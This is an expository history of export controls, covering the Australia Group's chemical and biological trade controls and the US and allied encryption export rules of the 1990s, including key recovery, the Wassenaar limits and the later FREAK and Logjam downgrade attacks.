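The United States treated almost the same research differently. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin published his study in *Nature* in May 2012 without an export licence, since American rules exempt research that scientists intend to publish. Both countries belong to the group and control exports of the same virus, but they disagreed about when a description of it counts as an export.

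The Dutch reading is logical, because if publishing were always exempt, anyone could avoid the controls on technology by publishing it. But the case also shows that a licence gives officials less control over information than over equipment. A licensing officer can attach conditions to the export of a fermenter, ask who will use it, and refuse the next one if the buyer misbehaves. A scientific paper goes to every reader at once, so the officer decides once and cannot revise the decision. Reviewers and government advisers in several countries had already read the manuscript before the Dutch officials decided.

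### What would have happened otherwise

Nobody can observe what Libya, Syria and others would have bought without the Australia Group, so its effect cannot be measured. Syria gives reason not to assume the effect was large, since in 2013, after 28 years of coordinated controls, it declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and precursors. But without the controls, it might have had more, or had it sooner.

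A few episodes come closer to showing a sale that was stopped. Zanders describes an Iranian order, around 1990, for a pesticide plant that would process phosphorus pentasulphide, a precursor of the nerve agent VX. A Dutch subsidiary of a British firm was going to build it. American officials lobbied within the group, and the Dutch government intervened to block the sale on a promise of confidentiality. Iran then approached Swiss and Italian firms, which withdrew after American pressure. European diplomats believed construction had stopped.

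This case shows the group at its best, with a refused buyer trying other members and finding that they had been warned. But the formal rules contributed little, because the chemical was then on the group's voluntary warning list and not on its core list of compulsory controls. Intelligence mattered more, as did a government's willingness to spend diplomatic effort on one pesticide plant. The United States might have done much the same without an Australia Group, though it would first have had to find the right official in each capital.

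Statistics are of limited help because licensing records are mostly confidential and public trade figures are often too coarse. In the Belgian order of 1989 that listed the group's nine core precursors, phosphoryl chloride and phosphorus trichloride shared one customs code, and three methylphosphonates shared another. A fall in trade under such a code could mean that the controls were working, or that demand for a harmless product under the same code had dropped. Isopropanol was easier to trace because it is traded in bulk under a code that covers few other products.

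Even with good figures, a researcher would have trouble separating the group's effect from that of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which restricts trade in some of the same chemicals. Brockmann points to a growing body of academic work suggesting that countries gain economically when they adopt comprehensive export controls, because suppliers of advanced technology trust them more. That is encouraging for outreach, but countries choose whether to adopt controls, and a government that builds a licensing system may already be courting such suppliers. The work also covers the standards of all the regimes together, and it does not examine whether a weapons programme slowed down.

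The Arms Control Association says the group's effectiveness is hard to gauge definitively, which seems right. The evidence suggests that controls made buying from members more expensive and difficult, most clearly where governments acted on shared intelligence, but that a determined state with money and front companies could still get a good deal of what it wanted.

### The quarrel with the weapons treaties

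Countries outside the group have objected to it almost from the start, citing the treaties that ban the weapons. A state that joins the Biological Weapons Convention gives up biological weapons for good, and in return the treaty promises the "fullest possible technical exchange" for peaceful purposes, a phrase non-aligned countries often quote. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar clause, Article XI, on economic and technical development. *Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Zanders and French, 1999) describes that treaty as above all a means of disarmament, but one that reaches deep into civilian industry. Non-aligned states argued that Article XI ruled out barriers to trade in chemicals between the treaty's parties. On this view, a country that has accepted inspections should not still need permission from a group it cannot join.

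Some critics also doubt that the members decide as equals. The New Delhi defence research institute IDSA (2008) argued that one dominant power's view of threats can shape what such a group does. India joined the Australia Group in 2018.

The members answer that the same treaties forbid them to help anyone acquire the weapons, and that licensing is how they comply. In the WTO's *International export regulations and controls*, the group's secretariat maintains that the controls do not hinder legitimate trade and even make it possible by creating confidence. Members have had a stronger legal argument since 2004, when UN Security Council Resolution 1540 obliged every state to maintain effective export controls.

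This answers the claim that export controls are illegal but leaves much of the grievance unanswered. Resolution 1540 requires controls but gives non-members no say in the lists that many of them copy. The guidelines promise not to impede trade that "could not contribute" to chemical or biological weapons, but almost any dual-use item could contribute, so the promise rules out few controls. American officials also add a national security review for China, which makes it harder to insist that the controls serve only one purpose.

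China has taken the complaint to the UN General Assembly, which adopted China's resolutions on "peaceful uses" of technology in 2021, 2022 and 2024. Many governments read them as an attack on all four export control regimes. Every Australia Group member voted against them or abstained. India abstained all three times, while Argentina abstained twice and then voted against. Kazakhstan, then the group's only adherent, voted for all three. Chile, which hoped to become an adherent, abstained each time.

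Brockmann thinks much of the support for the resolutions came from resentments that have little to do with the Australia Group, including those over unilateral sanctions and particular licence refusals. Kazakhstan's votes are still hard to dismiss, because its government had promised to follow the group's guidelines and sided with the critics anyway.

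## United States encryption exports in the 1990s: tiers by key length, buyer and country

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of its history it was a tool for armies, diplomats and spies, and intelligence agencies learned a great deal by breaking other countries' codes. Companies that sold good encryption abroad could make that work harder, so in the 1990s the United States sorted encryption exports into trust tiers, which it drew up largely on its own. The rules depended on the product's strength, the buyer's industry and the destination country. For two years they also depended on whether the manufacturer had promised to build something the government wanted.

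### What key length means

A key is a string of bits (zeros and ones). A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. If a cipher has no other weakness, an eavesdropper has to try keys until one produces a readable message. The time in seconds to try every key is 2^n divided by the number of keys tried per second. The table assumes a billion keys per second, which was far beyond an office computer of the 1990s but within reach of an agency with specialised machines.

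| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 2.3 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 10^22 years |

On average, a search finds the right key halfway through. A machine a thousand times faster would get through all the 56-bit keys in 20 hours but would still need 10^19 years for the 128-bit ones. A 40-bit product could keep out a curious colleague but not a government. The security of a 56-bit product depended on the eavesdropper's budget, and nobody could break a 128-bit product by searching for its key.

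The 56-bit length came from the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the American government adopted in 1977 for its own unclassified data and recommended to business. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) reports that IBM's original design had a 128-bit key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, recommended changes, and the final version had a 56-bit key. Critics suspected that the agency had weakened the standard on purpose. The shorter key did weaken it, though some of the agency's other changes seem to have strengthened it against an attack few people knew about at the time.

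### From munition to commercial product

Until the end of 1996, American law treated most encryption with keys longer than 40 bits as a weapon, listed on the United States Munitions List. The State Department licensed exports on the NSA's advice. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the law on dual-use items required officials to consider whether similar products were available abroad, but the arms export law did not.

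During the Cold War the allies coordinated these controls through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which restricted sales to the communist bloc. Any member could block another member's sale of a listed item. CoCom closed in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement that replaced it has no such veto. Wassenaar's list did not restrict mass-market encryption software, the sort sold over the counter, until December 1998, but the United States already did.

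The State Department generally allowed exports of commercial encryption with 40-bit keys, and it allowed some exports of DES software to financial institutions and American-controlled subsidiaries. Officials were therefore sorting exports by key length and buyer before a published rule set out the tiers.

In November 1996 President Clinton moved the licensing of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration (renamed BIS in 2002). The bureau's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) set out the new terms. Mass-market software with 40-bit keys could clear a one-time review in seven working days, after which the maker could sell it like other software. The bureau told exporters of other products to allow 40 days for a licence.

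Exports to every country except Canada, which was treated almost like an American state, needed a licence or an exception. The Bureau of Export Administration's rule *Encryption Items* (September 1998) counted putting encryption software on a website as an export unless the site checked the address of every computer that requested it and confirmed that the computer was in the United States or Canada.

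Although encryption was now officially a commercial product, the new rules were stricter than those for other dual-use items. The usual threshold for American content did not apply, so a German machine containing any controlled American encryption was still subject to American export rules. Electronic source code needed a licence even if it was already public, while the same code printed in a book did not. Officials justified this by saying they controlled what the software could do on a computer, not the ideas it expressed.

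### Key recovery in return for 56 bits

The government wanted companies and criminals to use encryption it could read with a warrant. In April 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls, with a copy of each key held in escrow by someone other than the caller. Virtually all the written comments opposed the plan, according to the National Research Council, but the government adopted it in 1994 as a voluntary standard.

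The 1996 rule pursued the same aim by easing exports of products with key recovery, a design that lets a third party, and so a government with legal authority, obtain the key. The Bureau of Export Administration required that officials be able to read the data "without the cooperation or knowledge of the user". After a one-time review, a licence exception let these products go almost anywhere, at any key length. The exporter also had to name a key recovery agent to hold the keys, and the agency had to approve the agent. The exception excluded Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria, which the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism.

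Manufacturers without a key recovery product could still export 56-bit encryption from January 1997 to the end of 1998 if they promised to work on one. A company had to file a business and marketing plan that explained how it would develop or sell key recovery products. Permission lapsed every six months unless the company had met the milestones in its plan. The agency later estimated that a plan took 40 hours to write and each progress report took eight.

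This was an unusual trust tier because it depended on the software maker's promise to develop key recovery rather than on who received the software. A customer in Brazil got the same 56-bit program whether or not its maker ever produced a version with key recovery. Officials were using access to export markets to get the industry to change its products. In September 1998 they dropped the requirement for 56-bit products, after years of resistance to key recovery from allies and industry.

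### Banks and the list of 45 countries

Banks were the first buyers to get the strongest products without key recovery. In May 1997 the Commerce Department explained that banks were subject to explicit legal requirements and had consistently given investigators transaction records in response to authorised requests. Police could therefore request information from a bank instead of using a recovery key to read its messages.

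That reasoning depends on the law where the bank operates, so officials needed a list of countries. RFE/RL's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls On Computer Encryption Technology* (1998) reports that a committee from the Treasury, Justice, State, Defense and Commerce departments compiled it using a long list of criteria. One of the main criteria was active participation in laws and treaties against money laundering. Galexia's *US Developments in Encryption Export Control* (1998) states that each of the 45 countries either belonged to the Financial Action Task Force, the international body against money laundering, or had passed laws against it.

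Officials announced 45 countries in July 1998, but the September rule named 44. The list included Anguilla, the Seychelles and Kenya, and left out South Korea, which had joined the Australia Group two years earlier. It also left out Mexico, then America's fourth-largest trading partner, though officials told RFE/RL that they intended "absolutely no" slight.

Choosing countries by their laws against money laundering made sense for banks, because a country that makes its banks keep records and hand them over offers what key recovery was supposed to provide. But in September 1998 Vice President Al Gore announced that insurers, health organisations and online merchants in the same countries would get similar treatment. Insurers are much like banks, but a law against money laundering is little evidence of whether a hospital or a bookshop will cooperate with the police. Officials reused a list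 that five departments had already agreed on.

### The tiers at the end of 1998

The new rule, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998), took effect on 31 December. It divided the main licence exception into a worldwide part and a part for listed countries. Officials had added the Czech Republic and the United States to the list, bringing it to 46 countries, so that foreign branches of Czech and American banks would qualify.

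In the table, "exception" means the exporter needed no individual licence once the government had reviewed the product. "Usually approved" means the exporter needed a licensing arrangement (a licence covering many sales), which officials would generally grant. The table omits the seven embargoed countries. It also omits Canada, where exporters could send any of these products without a licence.

| Buyer | Up to 56 bits, or any length with key recovery | Stronger, without key recovery: listed country | Stronger, without key recovery: other country |
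|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary of an American company | Exception | Exception | Exception |
| Bank or insurer | Exception | Exception | Usually approved |
| Civilian health organisation | Exception | Exception | Usually approved |
| Online merchant, for sales only | Exception | Exception | Usually approved |
| Other company, for internal use | Exception | Usually approved if "recoverable" and in one of 42 countries; otherwise case by case | Case by case |
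| Government department, army or private person | Exception | Case by case | Case by case |

"Recoverable" products were a looser category than key recovery products. They let someone other than the user access the unscrambled text without a stored key, for instance at a point in a company's network that its managers controlled. The 42 countries were those on the list except Croatia, Hong Kong, Singapore and the United States. The Bureau of Export Administration marked 22 names, including the United States, with a second star. Companies headquartered in those countries could usually get recoverable products for their subsidiaries elsewhere too.

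A bank in Frankfurt that wanted a general-purpose 128-bit program for its financial messages could get it under the exception, and so could its branch in Mexico City. A Mexican bank in the same city could get the program only if the supplier had a licensing arrangement. The country list did not apply to programs designed only to secure payments, so either bank could get one under the exception. A German carmaker that wanted strong encryption for its email would usually get it if the product was recoverable, and would otherwise have to wait for officials to consider its case.

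The permissions also restricted what buyers did with the software. Banks could use it to communicate with their customers, but the customers could not use it to communicate with each other. Merchants could secure orders and payments but not general messaging. To speed up the review, the exporter of a merchant product was supposed to explain how the design prevented customers from exchanging messages at more than 56 bits. Exporters had to report the names and addresses of health organisations and foreign merchants twice a year, but not of banks. Exports to drug manufacturers, military hospitals and arms makers required case-by-case review.

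The White House (1998) said the new policy would open almost 70 per cent of the world's economy to American encryption. Officials were already denying few applications. In fiscal year 1998 they received 1,753, approved 1,575, denied 13 and returned 165 without action, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption (Section 742.15)*. The denied sales were worth about $2 million and the returned ones about $378 million, so the number of denials understates how much business failed to get a licence. Some of the returned applications may have been incomplete or unnecessary.

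### The case for the controls

The government justified its export controls mainly on intelligence and crime grounds. In a 1996 memorandum, Clinton warned that encryption abroad could "jeopardize our foreign policy and national security interests" and that international criminals could use it to threaten Americans. The Bureau of Export Administration said that terrorists and drug smugglers, among others, would use it to hide their plans.

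Officials accepted that encryption also protected people. At the White House briefing recorded in USIS's *Gore, Other Officials on Encryption Exports* (1998), Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre said that 95 per cent of the Pentagon's communications travelled over public networks and needed strong encryption. He also wanted the military to be able to deal with terrorists and "rogue nations" that used the same tools. Tiers were an attempt to meet both needs by giving strong products to buyers whom the police could approach and withholding them from the rest.

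Software companies replied that foreign competitors would sell whatever American companies could not. The government countered that American products were more numerous and better on the whole, counting 963 of them in 1997 against 656 from 29 foreign countries. But it conceded in the same document that few customers examined the quality of the cryptography before buying, and that some foreign firms advertised the American controls as a reason to buy from them. Hidden flaws in a foreign product will not deter a buyer who chooses by price and advertised key length, though an intelligence agency might exploit them.

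Clinton's order went further, declaring that exports could do harm even where comparable foreign products existed. It added that facts about foreign availability could not go before the public or a court without exposing classified information. That may have been true, but it meant that outsiders could not check the order's central claim.

In a study requested by Congress, a National Research Council committee had already rejected that view of the debate in May 1996. Most of its members had security clearances, and they concluded that the public could debate encryption policy adequately without secret information. The committee judged that wider use of encryption would do the country more good than harm, even though it would hinder police and intelligence work. It recommended relaxing export controls step by step without abolishing them, and making 56-bit DES products easy to export at once.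 It also recommended quickly allowing exports of stronger products to approved companies that agreed to provide decrypted information on a lawful request. It advised against promoting key escrow aggressively before anyone had much experience running it.

The 1998 rules came fairly close to these recommendations. For two years in between, the government made 56-bit exports conditional on key recovery plans, the sort of promotion the committee had advised against.

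### Two versions of the same software

American customers could legally use encryption of any strength, so a company that sold at home and abroad had to choose between making one weak product and two separate versions. The industry complained that developing separate versions was impracticable, though browser makers released a 128-bit edition for Americans and Canadians and a 40-bit edition for everyone else. Programmers called the weak encryption "export-grade".

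The two versions still had to work together, since a shopper in Paris with an export browser might visit a shop in Ohio. To start a secure web connection, the browser sends a list of the encryption methods it supports and the server picks one. The designers of SSL, the protocol for these connections, therefore included export-grade methods in the standard list, and server software in the United States supported them alongside the strong ones. In the 1995 version of SSL, a connection could use a 128-bit key but send 88 of its bits unencrypted, which left an eavesdropper only 40 to guess.

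Some software also applied the buyer tiers automatically. Microsoft gave banks around the world 128-bit security through a special certificate, a digital credential that a server presents to a browser. The export browser used 128-bit encryption with servers that had this certificate and weak encryption with all others.

SSL's successor, TLS, became a standard in 1999 and still included export-grade encryption methods. The US government lifted most of its limits on encryption exports in January 2000. Engineers then had no legal reason to keep the weak methods, but removing them might have cut off users with old browsers, and leaving them in seemed harmless.

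### FREAK and Logjam

In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack that used leftover export-grade encryption against people with modern browsers. It targets RSA, in which the server publishes a large number as its public key and anyone who can split that number into its prime factors can break the encryption. RSA keys have to be much longer than the keys in the earlier table, because factoring is far quicker than trying every possible key. Export-grade RSA used 512-bit numbers. Adrian (2016), who helped measure the damage, describes how the attack works in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*.

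1. The attacker sits between a browser and a server, for example on a public wireless network.
2. The browser asks for strong RSA, and the attacker changes the request to export-grade RSA.
3. The server replies with a 512-bit key and signs it.
4. Because of a bug, the browser accepts the weak key even though it never asked for one.
5. The attacker factors the 512-bit number, which cost about $100 in rented computing time, and can then read and alter everything the two sides send.

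Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues at the University of Michigan scanned every public web server that offered secure connections. On 3 March 2015, 36.7 per cent of those with certificates that browsers trusted still accepted export-grade RSA. A week later the share was 6.5 per cent, mostly because large content delivery networks, which host sites for many customers, had disabled it. According to Censys' *The FREAK Attack*, the share among all secure servers fell from 26.3 to 11.8 per cent over the same period. Among the top million sites, it fell only from 9.6 to 8.5 per cent. The vulnerable sites included those of the NSA, the White House and the FBI's crime-reporting service, according to Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2015).

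An attacker also needed a vulnerable browser. Adrian tested the browsers of people who visited the project's website and found that about 18 per cent of 1.2 million page loads came from vulnerable browsers. The sample was biased because it counted repeat visits and came from people who had heard about the flaw, at a time when browser makers were already fixing it.

Logjam followed two months later. It attacks Diffie–Hellman, another way for a browser and a server to agree on a secret. The two sides share a large prime p and a number g. The server picks a secret b and sends g^b mod p (the remainder after dividing g^b by p), and the browser picks a secret a and sends g^a mod p. Both can then compute the shared secret, g^(ab) mod p, but an eavesdropper cannot without finding a or b. Export rules limited p to 512 bits.

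Finding b is slow, but most of the work depends only on p. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) spent about a week on each of two common primes, using thousands of processor cores for part of the time, and could then break an individual connection in a median of 70 seconds. Of the top million secure sites, 8.4 per cent accepted export-grade Diffie–Hellman, and 92 per cent of those used one of the two primes. Among all servers with trusted certificates, the paper gives the share accepting it as 3.4 per cent in one place and 4.9 per cent in another. Logjam exploited a flaw in the protocol itself, whereas FREAK needed a bug in the browser. The server's signature did not cover which method it had chosen, so the browser could not tell that someone had switched it.

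A third attack, DROWN, came in March 2016 and used the export-grade methods of the 1995 protocol. Adrian reports that 33 per cent of all secure web servers were vulnerable on the day of the announcement.

These are counts of servers that an attacker could have exploited, and nobody knows how many connections attackers broke. The export rules were only one cause. Programmers wrote the bug behind FREAK, and server operators kept the old methods for 15 years after they had stopped serving any purpose. Still, Adrian argues that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted the rules before engineers wrote SSL's 1996 version. This seems right, since nobody would have designed a deliberately weak option without the rules.

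Adrian concludes more broadly that governments cannot assign cryptography by nationality, because internet traffic crosses borders. This argument is most persuasive for software that has to communicate with other software. A bank's internal encryption program could be strong in Frankfurt and weak in Mexico City without affecting anyone else, but a web server in Ohio had to support both strong and weak encryption, so the weak encryption meant for foreigners ended up in the American product.

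## How allies refused key recovery and the encryption rules were relaxed

Key recovery could not work in one country alone. If American programs included a spare key for the police and German programs did not, anyone who worried about the police could buy a German one. The Clinton administration accepted that it needed a global agreement and began seeking one in 1996. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), an international survey by a Washington group that opposed the policy, reports that David Aaron, the American envoy for encryption, travelled the world urging governments to adopt key escrow, as key recovery was first called. American officials also pressed the case in the OECD, an organisation of 29 mostly rich countries, and in the Wassenaar Arrangement, the export control regime that covers encryption.

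### The OECD guidelines of 1997

In 1996 the United States asked the OECD to write guidelines on cryptography policy. The OECD usually took two years to reach consensus on such a text, but this time it gave a core group one year. The American delegation, led by the Justice Department, the FBI and the NSA, lobbied for key escrow, and France and Britain backed it. Japan's trade ministry and the Scandinavian countries strongly opposed the scheme, and the Scandinavian countries argued that it would undermine trust.

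The OECD published the guidelines in March 1997 as eight non-binding principles. One gives users the right to choose any cryptographic method, subject to applicable law. Another says national policies "may allow lawful access" to encrypted data or to the keys, as long as they respect the other principles as far as possible. Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, a 2001 history of the debate in Congress, stresses the word "may" and concludes that the OECD neither endorsed nor rejected police access to keys. Koops (2005), in *Crypto Law Survey*, likewise judges the text vague enough for a government to favour either privacy or law enforcement. This amounted to a defeat for Washington, because buyers could still shop in any country that had not adopted the optional scheme.

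That October, the European Commission turned against the idea. It argued that key escrow would not wholly prevent criminals from using encryption, while restrictions could stop law-abiding companies and citizens from protecting themselves against crime. An ad hoc group of cryptographers and computer scientists also objected that a store of spare keys gives intruders a new way to reach the data, and that a system large enough to satisfy the police would be expensive and less secure.

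Estonia faced pressure from both sides, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center. NATO representatives reportedly pressed it to adopt key recovery as a condition of joining the alliance, while Germany reportedly warned Estonia that it would have to follow EU policy before joining the Union.

### The Wassenaar limits of December 1998

The United States also wanted other governments to control the mass-market software that it already controlled. CoCom had exempted such software in 1991, along with software in the public domain, and Wassenaar kept the exemption. Koops lists five members that controlled it anyway: Australia, France, New Zealand, Russia and the United States. A German firm could therefore sell a 128-bit program over the counter to customers abroad while an American firm could not.

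On 2 and 3 December 1998, the 33 Wassenaar governments met in Vienna and rewrote the encryption entry. The text appears in *Wassenaar Arrangement 1998*, an extract compiled by the civil liberties group Electronic Frontiers Australia.

| Type of product | Exempt from control |
|---|---|
| Ordinary (symmetric) encryption | Keys up to 56 bits |
| RSA | Numbers up to 512 bits |
| Diffie–Hellman | Primes up to 512 bits |
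| Elliptic-curve methods, which need shorter keys for the same strength | Up to 112 bits |
| Mass-market products | Symmetric keys up to 64 bits |
| Public domain software | Any length |
| Products only for digital signatures or authentication | Any length |
| Equipment limited to banking or money transactions | Any length |

To count as mass-market, a product had to be sold at retail without restriction, be installable without much help from the supplier, and have encryption that users could not easily change. A 64-bit key has 256 times as many possible values as a 56-bit one, so the concession to retail products was real but small.

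The United States won a limit on the strength of encryption in mass-market software, which the common list had not previously capped. *The Wassenaar Arrangement and Encryption Exports* (Shehadeh, 1999) reports the administration's claim that this closed a loophole that had given foreign companies a competitive edge over American ones.

The Americans did not get favourable export terms for key recovery products. The German economics ministry announced this with some satisfaction in a statement headed "No 'key recovery' for cryptographic products", which Möller (1998) translated for a cryptography mailing list in *German government press release on Wassenaar*.

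The ministry also pointed out that the 64-bit ceiling would lapse after two years unless the members renewed it unanimously. Export control regimes normally require consensus to remove an item from the list, so one member can keep a control in place. Because this ceiling needed consensus to continue, any member could end it by refusing to renew it. The members dropped it at their meeting of 30 November and 1 December 2000.

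The new text also did not address software sent over the internet. In May 1999 the American attorney general, Janet Reno, wrote to the German justice minister that online distribution "will render Wassenaar's controls immaterial" unless governments dealt with it. Telepolis printed the letter in *USA urges ban on encryption products over the Internet* and asked Hubertus Soquat, an adviser in the German economics ministry, about it. He would not confirm that it existed, but he said controlling public domain software would be incompatible with German policy.

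Opinions differed on who had won in Vienna. The German ministry described the outcome as a loosening of controls because it exempted weaker hardware and whole classes of consumer equipment. Hans-Christian Ströbele, a member of parliament for the Greens, part of the governing coalition, complained that Germany had given in to American pressure. The Finnish prime minister, Paavo Lipponen, attributed the changes to the "very powerful position of the United States". Both views are partly right, but the Americans had secured only a temporary limit, which each government would apply through its own licensing.

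### What individual allies decided

Ireland published its policy in June 1998. Users could choose any encryption method, and the state would not regulate production, import or use except to secure lawful access. The government would legislate to make users hand over either the readable text or the key on lawful demand, rather than collect keys in advance. Like key recovery, this was meant to give police access, but they would have to approach the suspect, who would then know about the investigation, and they would get nothing in real time.

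Ireland continued to license exports, as Wassenaar and EU rules required. Monthly figures collected by the Electronic Privacy Information Center total 99 encryption licences between January and October 1998, for destinations that included Germany, the United States, Egypt and China. The government also had to consider its domestic industry, which included Baltimore Technologies, a growing Dublin seller of strong encryption.

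In February 1998 Canada consulted the public on a paper whose options went as far as mandatory access to encrypted data. Eight months later the industry minister announced the result in a speech, *Canada's Cryptography Policy* (Manley, 1998). Canadians could develop, import and use whatever encryption they wished, and the government would not make key recovery mandatory. It would encourage firms to keep spare keys for stored data, and would do so itself, arguing that a business needs a way back into its own files if it loses a key.

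On exports, Manley promised to keep within Canada's Wassenaar commitments while taking "into account the practices of other countries". Canada had reason to be careful. Its core encryption companies, about 20 in number with sales of roughly $300 million, earned over 95 per cent of their 1997 revenue in North America, where they could sell without restriction. Koops notes that encryption imported from the United States remained under American export rules in Canada. The government honoured those rules for American products but loosened controls on Canadian ones. After the Vienna meeting, officials said a 128-bit mass-market program would need only a one-time general licence.

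Finland had turned down key escrow at an OECD meeting in December 1995, and its policy of October 1998 confirmed that escrow would not be mandatory. Suspects would not have to help the police decrypt anything, although the police could demand keys from a company that held them. Finland had two exporters to protect, the phone maker Nokia and the encryption firm Data Fellows, and Lipponen had complained about how the Vienna limits came about, but his government adopted them. It waited until the members lifted the 64-bit ceiling, and three days later announced that Finnish firms would be able to export mass-market software of any key length from the spring of 2001.

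France is the most telling case because it had adopted a version of the American idea and had sided with the United States at the OECD. A 1996 law let people use strong encryption freely only if they deposited their keys with an approved agency. On 19 January 1999 the prime minister, Lionel Jospin, announced that his government would abandon the scheme. He said the law severely restricted encryption without letting the authorities fight its criminal use effectively, and that it risked isolating France from its main partners.

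New legislation would take time, so the government raised the limit for permitted encryption from 40 to 128 bits by decree that March. It kept some formalities, and a law removed all restrictions on using encryption only in 2004. In exchange, Jospin had promised the police new powers and more technical resources. Under a 2001 law, anyone who refuses an order to decrypt can go to prison for up to three years.

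Britain was the other main supporter of the American position, but in May 1999 a Cabinet Office task force concluded that making key escrow a condition of licensing would not give the police reasonably assured access to messages. The Foundation for Information Policy Research (1999), a British think tank, welcomed the finding.

Germany had led the opposition in Europe, but until 1999 its ministries disagreed about restricting encryption. Kuner (1999), in *Announcement of German Government Crypto Policy*, notes that the cabinet statement of 2 June was the first position all of them had accepted, including the interior and economics ministries, whose views had been very different. The official English text is the German government's five-point *Key Elements of Germany's Encryption Policy* (1999).

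1. The government will not restrict the availability of encryption in Germany and will actively support its spread.
2. It will help users trust encryption products by making their security easier to verify.
3. It considers German manufacturers' ability to make strong encryption indispensable to the security of the state, the economy and society.
4. Strong encryption must not undermine lawful surveillance, so ministries will watch developments and report in two years, and the government will improve the technical skills of the police and security services.
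5. It will cooperate internationally and supports open standards developed by the market.

In the third point, German ministers said their country would be less secure if it had to buy encryption from abroad, whereas American officials treated strong foreign encryption mainly as a threat to national security. The ministers had some reason for this view, because American export rules had already made Germany's information security agency cautious about recommending American products. The fourth point left room for the government to change its mind, but the government admitted that criminal use of encryption had not yet caused a serious problem. According to *"Cornerstones of German Encryption Policy" from 1999 are still in place* (Monroy, 2015), the interior ministry still stood by the principles 16 years later.

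Israel fits none of these patterns. It was not a member of Wassenaar, and a 1974 order required anyone who made, used, imported or exported encryption to get a licence from the defence ministry. In July 1997 the industry ministry's chief scientist, Orna Berry, told the *Jerusalem Post* that Israel's legal system had given in to American pressure over its encryption laws. Israel's rules were stricter than those of the United States, which never restricted domestic use, but the government does not appear to have enforced them much, and the Israeli company Check Point had the largest share of the world firewall market in 1997.

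### Broken promises and refusals

None of these governments had made an international commitment to key recovery, so none broke one. The OECD text left the choice to them, and the Wassenaar members rejected the American proposal before it became a rule. France did reverse its policy, but it did so by dropping a domestic law.

All 33 governments did accept the 64-bit ceiling, but Canada and Germany then formally complied with it while giving up most of its effect. They could do this because Wassenaar leaves licensing to its members, and a general licence still counts as a control. From April 1999, EU firms could export mass-market encryption to other EU countries under a general licence with no limit on key length. Denmark came closest to open refusal. After its representative accepted the changes in Vienna, the Danish parliament and the government's IT security council objected.

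Before 1998, the United States and four other countries departed furthest from the common list by ignoring its exemption. Their controls were stricter than the list required, which members are allowed to do. American firms bore the cost, and the Vienna ceiling was an attempt to share it with firms in other member countries.

### Counting foreign products

The best-known evidence for American companies' complaint about foreign rivals came from *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a survey that George Washington University published on 10 June 1999. It updated a count that the security company Trusted Information Systems had kept since 1993. The researchers posted a call for information to nine newsgroups and mailing lists, went through trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searched the web. The web search produced most of the new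 entries. For each product, they recorded the maker, the country, the algorithms and how customers could get it.

The researchers found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 products in December 1997. Britain had 139 and Germany 104. At least 167 used one of five algorithms that they classed as strong, most often Triple DES, which applies the 56-bit standard three times with two or three keys. They also found 512 foreign companies that made or distributed encryption products, in at least 67 countries.

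The number that mattered for the policy was 167, since American firms could already export 56-bit products to most of the world by then. This figure doesn't measure how widely the products were used, because a program with ten users counts as much as one with ten million, and the survey has no sales data for the products as a whole. Some of the growth reflects better searching. For example, five of Mexico's six products came from one company that was new to the researchers. The survey received funding from Americans for Computer Privacy, the industry's lobbying coalition, and two of its five authors worked for Network Associates, an American company that sold encryption.

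Network Associates had already shown how easily a firm could get round the controls. American rules allowed the export of printed source code, so in March 1998 it arranged for a Swiss company to develop a version of PGP, a 128-bit email program, from source code published in a book. A Dutch firm then sold the result under the PGP name.

The survey does show that a buyer refused by an American supplier could find strong encryption elsewhere. Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign products comparable in quality to American ones, on average, after buying or downloading a number of them. Most were made in allied countries. Of the 35 countries, 26 belonged to Wassenaar, so the United States was losing sales chiefly to suppliers in countries with which it was supposed to be coordinating.

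The clearest example of lost business came from a Commerce Department advisory committee, whose findings the survey reprinted. Brokat, a German firm, sold banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. By September 1998 it had half of the European market for internet banking software, though it had barely existed four years earlier. Encryption accounted for a tenth or less of its revenue, so American companies were losing sales of the products that contained encryption as well as of encryption itself.

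Key recovery had made matters worse. The same committee reported that European governments and competitors were telling customers that every American product had a back door. This was untrue, but American policy made it easy to believe. In January 1999 India's defence research organisation issued a "red alert" against American network security software, saying that the NSA could break anything the United States allowed companies to export.

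### The rules of 2000

On 16 September 1999 the administration announced that it would lift most of the limits, and the new rule took effect on 14 January 2000. Companies could now export encryption of any key length, without key recovery, to non-government customers in every country except the seven listed as sponsors of terrorism. The separate terms for banks, insurers, hospitals and online merchants became mostly unnecessary. Customers who had been allowed to use a product only inside their own company could now use it to communicate with other firms.

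According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), the government kept three powers. Officials would review products before sale, exporters would report on sales afterwards, and strong encryption for foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern would still require licensing. The agency also decided which products counted as retail, based on their functions, sales volume and distribution. Publicly available source code could be exported freely if its author charged no royalty for its use.

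These terms still left American sellers at a disadvantage in Europe. In June 2000 the EU adopted a new dual-use regulation, in force from 29 September, that removed most controls on encryption trade between members. It also created a general authorisation for exports to ten friendly countries: Australia, Canada, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Poland, Switzerland and the United States. A German company could therefore sell strong encryption to the Polish government without an individual licence, while an American competitor needed one.

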